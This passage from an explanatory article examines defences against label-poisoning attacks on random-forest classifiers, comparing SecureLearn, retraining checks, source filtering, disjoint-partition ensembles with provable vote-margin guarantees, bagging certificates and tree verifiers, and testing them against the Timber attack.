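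The altered copies may also do less than intended. The formula for making them multiplies each feature's value by its importance, adds a small constant, and then adds 0.01 to the feature or subtracts 0.01 from it, depending on the sign of the result. If no value is negative, as with ordinary pixel values, it always adds 0.01, however important the feature is.

Paracha tested SecureLearn on flower measurements (Iris) and two collections of handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS), none of which is sensor data. These are the forests' average recalls under random flips, compared with the older relabelling method of Paudice and colleagues:

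| Dataset and defence | 10% flipped | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, relabelling | 87.2% | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| Iris, SecureLearn | 94.9% | 97.0% | 92.1% |
| MNIST, relabelling | 88.6% | 85.2% | 82.0% |
| MNIST, SecureLearn | 90.8% | 86.3% | 83.4% |
| USPS, relabelling | 91.1% | 87.7% | 80.1% |
| USPS, SecureLearn | 95.3% | 90.2% | 89.2% |

SecureLearn did better in all nine comparisons, but by only 1 to 2 points on MNIST. Iris has just 150 records, so its figures depend heavily on chance.

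Plain relabelling scores close to 90%, 85% and 80% on both digit collections, which is what a perfect forest would score if the test labels contained the same share of flips. Paracha describes the test set as part of the combined dataset, which includes the poisoned records. If false labels remained in the test set, the scores in the table partly reflect how many test labels each method repaired, and the forests may be more accurate than those scores suggest.

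The reported repair rates are also doubtful. Under random label flips on MNIST, Paracha gives a correction rate of 30% to 48% for the random forest and 92% to 95% for naive Bayes. The relabelling and outlier steps come before training and do not use the model, so the rates should be about the same for both. It is unclear which model's rates, if either, describe the repair.

### Watching for a sudden drop at retraining

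An operator who retrains regularly can compare each new model with the last. In *Cross-validation for detecting label poisoning attacks*, Yasarathna, Munasinghe and colleagues (2024) suggest treating a significant change in performance during retraining as a sign of possible label poisoning. They report that experiments with random forests confirmed the strategy.

The check is more sensitive if the operator scores the new batch separately. Suppose a two-class forest is 95% accurate on 7,352 old windows, and a new batch of 735 windows has 20% of its labels flipped at random. If the forest still predicts the true classes equally well, its apparent accuracy on the new batch falls by about 18 points. If the operator scores the old and new windows together, only 1.8% of the labels are false and apparent accuracy falls by 1.6 points, which the operator could easily mistake for the effect of an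 ordinary change in the weather or the machines.

A drop shows that something has changed, but the cause could be a worn bearing, a new type of sensor or a change in how staff apply the labels, rather than poisoning. An attacker could also avoid a sudden change by adding false labels slowly, and cross-validation still misses consistent relabelling.

### Tracing bad sensors by origin

A poisoned record may look ordinary, but an attacker who controls one gateway poisons many records from the same source. Baracaldo and colleagues use the shared source to find them. The defender groups records by source, trains a model with and without each group, and discards a group if the model performs better without it.

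Testing groups of records takes much less computation than testing records individually. With the phone dataset's 21 or so training volunteers, the defender needs about 22 forests to leave out one volunteer at a time, compared with 7,353 to leave out one window at a time. The effect is also easier to measure, because removing a dishonest volunteer takes away nearly 5% of the training data, whereas removing one window rarely changes accuracy on a test set. Suppose removing that volunteer corrects the forest's predictions on 18 of 1,000 trusted test windows and makes 6 others wrong. Accuracy then rises by 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.5.

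The advantage shrinks when there are many small sources. In a project with 10,000 contributors, leaving out any one changes almost nothing, so the defender would need to leave out larger groups, such as all the phones that joined on the same day. Colluding sources can also hide one another, because when the defender removes one, the model still learns the false pattern from the rest.

The test set has to include all the important conditions. If a single sensor supplied every example of a rare failure, removing that sensor will appear harmless on a test set without that failure. The defender also needs to know reliably where each record came from. An attacker who can forge device identifiers can spread poisoned records across many uncompromised sources or make an uncompromised sensor appear to be the source of the poison.

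### Forests on disjoint parts of the data

Anisetti and colleagues limited each poisoned record's influence without removing it. They split the training table into N parts with no records in common, trained a separate random forest on each, and combined the forests' predictions by vote. Each record therefore affects only one of the N forests, whereas in an ordinary forest it is in the training data for about 63% of the trees.

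To assign records, the program joins each record's feature values into a string and applies a hash function, which turns the string into a number that looks random. It divides this number by N and uses the remainder to place the record in one of N groups. It then deals out each group's records in turn to the N training sets, so that the sets are nearly equal in size.

These are the average accuracies on the team's four datasets under random label flips:

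| Dataset | Forests | No flips | 10% | 20% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk molecules | 1 | 91.9% | 88.4% | 84.3% | 69.5% |
| | 3 | 91.1% | 89.6% | 89.2% | 75.7% |
| | 21 | 88.2% | 89.0% | 87.5% | 81.4% |
| Android malware | 1 | 98.8% | 96.5% | 92.2% | 76.3% |
| | 3 | 98.5% | 98.1% | 96.7% | 84.0% |
| | 21 | 97.1% | 97.2% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Spam emails | 1 | 94.9% | 91.7% | 88.8% | 77.5% |
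| | 3 | 93.4% | 93.1% | 91.8% | 83.8% |
| | 21 | 90.1% | 90.5% | 90.9% | 90.2% |
| Retinal images | 1 | 69.9% | 68.1% | 63.9% | 52.3% |
| | 3 | 68.8% | 68.5% | 62.3% | 58.6% |
| | 21 | 67.6% | 66.2% | 65.3% | 58.3% |

At a flip rate of 35%, using 21 forests raised accuracy by 20 points on the malware data and 12 on the musk data. Without flips, it lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on the malware data, 3.7 on the musk data and 4.8 on the spam data. Accuracy fell because each forest trained on fewer records, only about 78 for the musk data.

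At a flip rate of 10%, an ensemble of three forests did better than a single forest or an ensemble of 21 on every dataset, and it lowered performance on clean data by at most 1.5 points. An operator who expects only a few false labels would therefore do better with a small ensemble, and a large one is worth using only if the operator expects a great many.

#### Why splitting helps

Splitting the data among several forests helps because they share no records, so randomly flipped labels cause different mistakes in each forest. If each of 21 forests independently has a 65% chance of classifying a window correctly, the majority is right 92% of the time. Trees in one ordinary forest share most of their training records, so their mistakes cancel out less. Splitting doesn't remove false labels, however. If 35% of the labels in the whole table are false, about 35% of those in each part are false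 too.

A single forest should gain some of the same benefit if each tree draws a small sample, because the trees would share fewer records. Anisetti and colleagues did not test such a forest, so their results do not show how much of the improvement requires strictly separate parts of the data.

Splitting did not help against falsified feature values. In the team's three tests of such attacks, a single forest lost an average of 0.4 points and the ensembles lost 0.5. An operator whose labels are safe would therefore gain no protection from splitting.

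The extra computation is manageable. On the malware data, the single forest took 3.2 seconds to train, while the slowest ensemble took 2.3 seconds because its forests trained in parallel. Total processor time rose from about 25 to 45 seconds at worst, and memory use from about 1 to 3.75 gigabytes.

### How many changes a vote can withstand

When each forest is trained on a disjoint part of the data, a defender can prove that a particular prediction would survive a limited number of changes, whichever records the attacker picks. Suppose the most popular class leads the next by m votes. If the attacker alters one part, the forest trained on it may change its vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading class to its closest rival, which reduces the lead by two.

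After the attacker has altered k parts, the lead is therefore at least m − 2k. The prediction cannot change if

2k < m

How many parts one changed record can alter depends on how the program assigns records. If the assignment cannot change, the answer is one. This is the case when a hash of the features decides and the attacker flips only the label. If the attacker changes a feature value, the hash changes too, and the record may move. Then two parts change, because one loses a record and another gains it. For a vote among 21 forests, the guarantees are:

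| Votes | Lead | Label flips withstood | Feature edits withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 0 | 21 | 10 | 5 |
| 18 to 3 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| 14 to 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 11 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the forests vote 18 to 3, seven label flips can alter at most seven forests, so the majority still wins by at least 11 to 10. An eighth flip could reverse the result.

#### What can break the proof

Anisetti and colleagues assign the records to training sets in turn, which weakens this proof. A label flip still affects only one training set, because it changes neither the hash nor the order of the records. But if the attacker inserts a record or changes a feature value, every later record in the same group may move to a different training set, so one change could affect all 21 forests. Assigning records by the hash alone avoids this problem, although the training sets will differ slightly in size.

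Hashing alone also has an advantage against injected copies. Identical copies of a target have the same hash, so they all go to the same part and can change only one vote. To overturn a unanimous vote, an attacker would need slightly different versions in at least 11 parts.

The proof also requires each forest to depend only on its own part of the table. If the developers rescale a column using the mean of the whole table, one extreme reading affects every forest. Each forest's random seed must stay fixed too.

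Overlapping windows let one falsified sensor reading affect several parts. In the phone dataset, each reading appears in two windows, and changing a window may move it to another part, so up to four parts can change. Assigning whole devices to parts by serial number would be safer. A compromised sensor could then affect only one of the 21 votes, however many of its readings the attacker falsified, and a unanimous vote would withstand any 10 compromised sensors. But each forest would learn from fewer devices.

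#### The price of larger guarantees

With 21 voters, the defence can guarantee a prediction against at most 10 changed records, however large the training set is. In the phone dataset, 10 flips are 0.14% of the training windows. To guarantee a prediction against flips in 1% of the windows, or 73, the defender would need a unanimous vote from at least 147 forests, each trained on about 50 windows.

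Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, note that some ensembles with formal guarantees need more than 1,000 models. Their newer defence uses a moderate number of models. Instead of assigning records at random, it scores each record's risk of being poisoned and uses the scores to decide which of several disjoint parts the record should join. It doesn't delete or relabel any records, since a mistaken repair can do harm. They report that it is more robust than existing ensembles, provided that the training set is "sufficiently robust".

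The vote-margin proof does not carry over directly to this method, because a record's risk score depends on the rest of the training set. One flipped label could change the scores of other records and move those records to different parts.

### Guarantees for bagging and for single trees

In bagging, each model learns from records drawn at random with replacement, as each tree in a random forest does. Bena and colleagues cite a method by Jia and colleagues (2021) as an example of bagging with a formal guarantee. The method relies mainly on the fact that changed records do not affect a model whose sample contains none of them.

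Suppose the attacker changes r of n records and each model's sample consists of s draws. The chance that a sample includes at least one changed record is

δ = 1 − (1 − r/n)^s

If the models vote for the leading class with probability p_A and for its closest rival with probability p_B, the attack can lower the first by at most δ and raise the second by at most δ. The leader stays ahead if

p_A − p_B > 2δ

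With 7,352 windows, samples of 50 draws, and a lead of 90% to 10%, the condition holds as long as δ is below 40%, which allows up to 74 changed windows, or about 1% of the table. However, a model trained on 50 windows may be much less accurate than one trained on thousands, so such a large lead may be rare.

This formula gives no guarantee for an ordinary random forest. When each sample has as many draws as the table has records, a single changed record gives δ = 63%, so the lead would have to exceed 126 percentage points, which is impossible. This agrees with the calculation that one false copy can win a majority of the trees' votes.

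The defender has to estimate the probabilities in the formula from a limited number of models. With 1,000 models, a vote share of 90% has a standard error of nearly 1 percentage point. The guarantee therefore holds with a stated level of confidence, while the proof for disjoint parts has no such uncertainty.

#### Checking a single tree

A verifier instead checks whether any permitted change to the training data could alter a tree's prediction for a particular input. Calzavara and colleagues mention that such verifiers exist for decision trees, and Drews and colleagues published one in 2020.

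A verifier can calculate the best and worst case for each split, since training a tree on every possible poisoned table would take too long. For example, suppose a table has 100 similar copies of each of the eight example windows, and an attacker may flip 10 labels. The test "spread ≤ 0.10" has a Gini gain of 0.30, and the worst 10 flips reduce it to 0.276. The next-best tests have gains of 0.167, and the 10 flips that increase them most raise them only to 0.175. The attacker therefore can't make any of these tests replace the original split.

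If the tree stops after this split, a new window with a spread of 0.04 lands in a leaf with 300 standing windows. At least 290 of them keep their labels, so the prediction is certain to remain "standing".

The same proof fails for a fully grown tree, because the new window might land in a leaf with one of the 10 false labels. The number of possible trees also grows with each added level, because the proof has to cover every split the training algorithm might choose. Proofs of this kind are therefore most useful for shallow trees, but forests usually consist of deep ones.

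### Timber against two defences

The attack with the greatest measured effect on small forests is Timber, which chooses flips by their effect on the trained trees. Calzavara and colleagues tested it against nearest-neighbour relabelling and a form of bagging that trains 5 to 40 forests on small subsets. The attacker flipped 10% of the training labels. These are the resulting F1 scores for the full version of Timber:

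| Dataset | Clean | Poisoned, no defence | Relabelling | Bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Each defence recovered an average of 0.15 of the F1 score across this version and the one with early stopping. Relabelling left a loss of 0.17, and bagging left 0.16.

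The averages cover large differences between datasets. Both defences nearly repaired the Breast Cancer model, whose classes are so easy to separate that a tree with one split has an F1 score of 0.95. Neither recovered half of the loss on Musk2. The attacker had mislabelled about two thirds of that dataset's positive class, and a vote between neighbours or forests can help only where true labels still have a local majority.

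These results may overstate how well the defences work. Calzavara and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest F1 score on validation data, which they describe as the best case for the defender. They also appear to have chosen the label flips against the undefended forest. An attacker who expected relabelling could instead flip the labels of groups of neighbouring records.

Timber flipped about 368 labels on Spambase, too many for any guarantee to apply. With 40 voters and each record in only one subset, the guarantee for even a unanimous prediction covers at most 19 label flips.

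The guarantee for 21 forests covers every possible attack, but only up to 10 label flips. When 35% of the malware labels were flipped at random, the table contained about 4,060 false labels, or some 190 for each of the 21 forests. The high accuracy in that test shows that random flips on this scale mostly cancelled out, but it is weak evidence of how the forests would handle flips chosen by an attacker. On one version of the spam collection, 21 forests lost no accuracy when 35% of the labels were flipped at random. On another version, bagging still left an F1 loss of 0.06 when Timber flipped only 10% of the labels.
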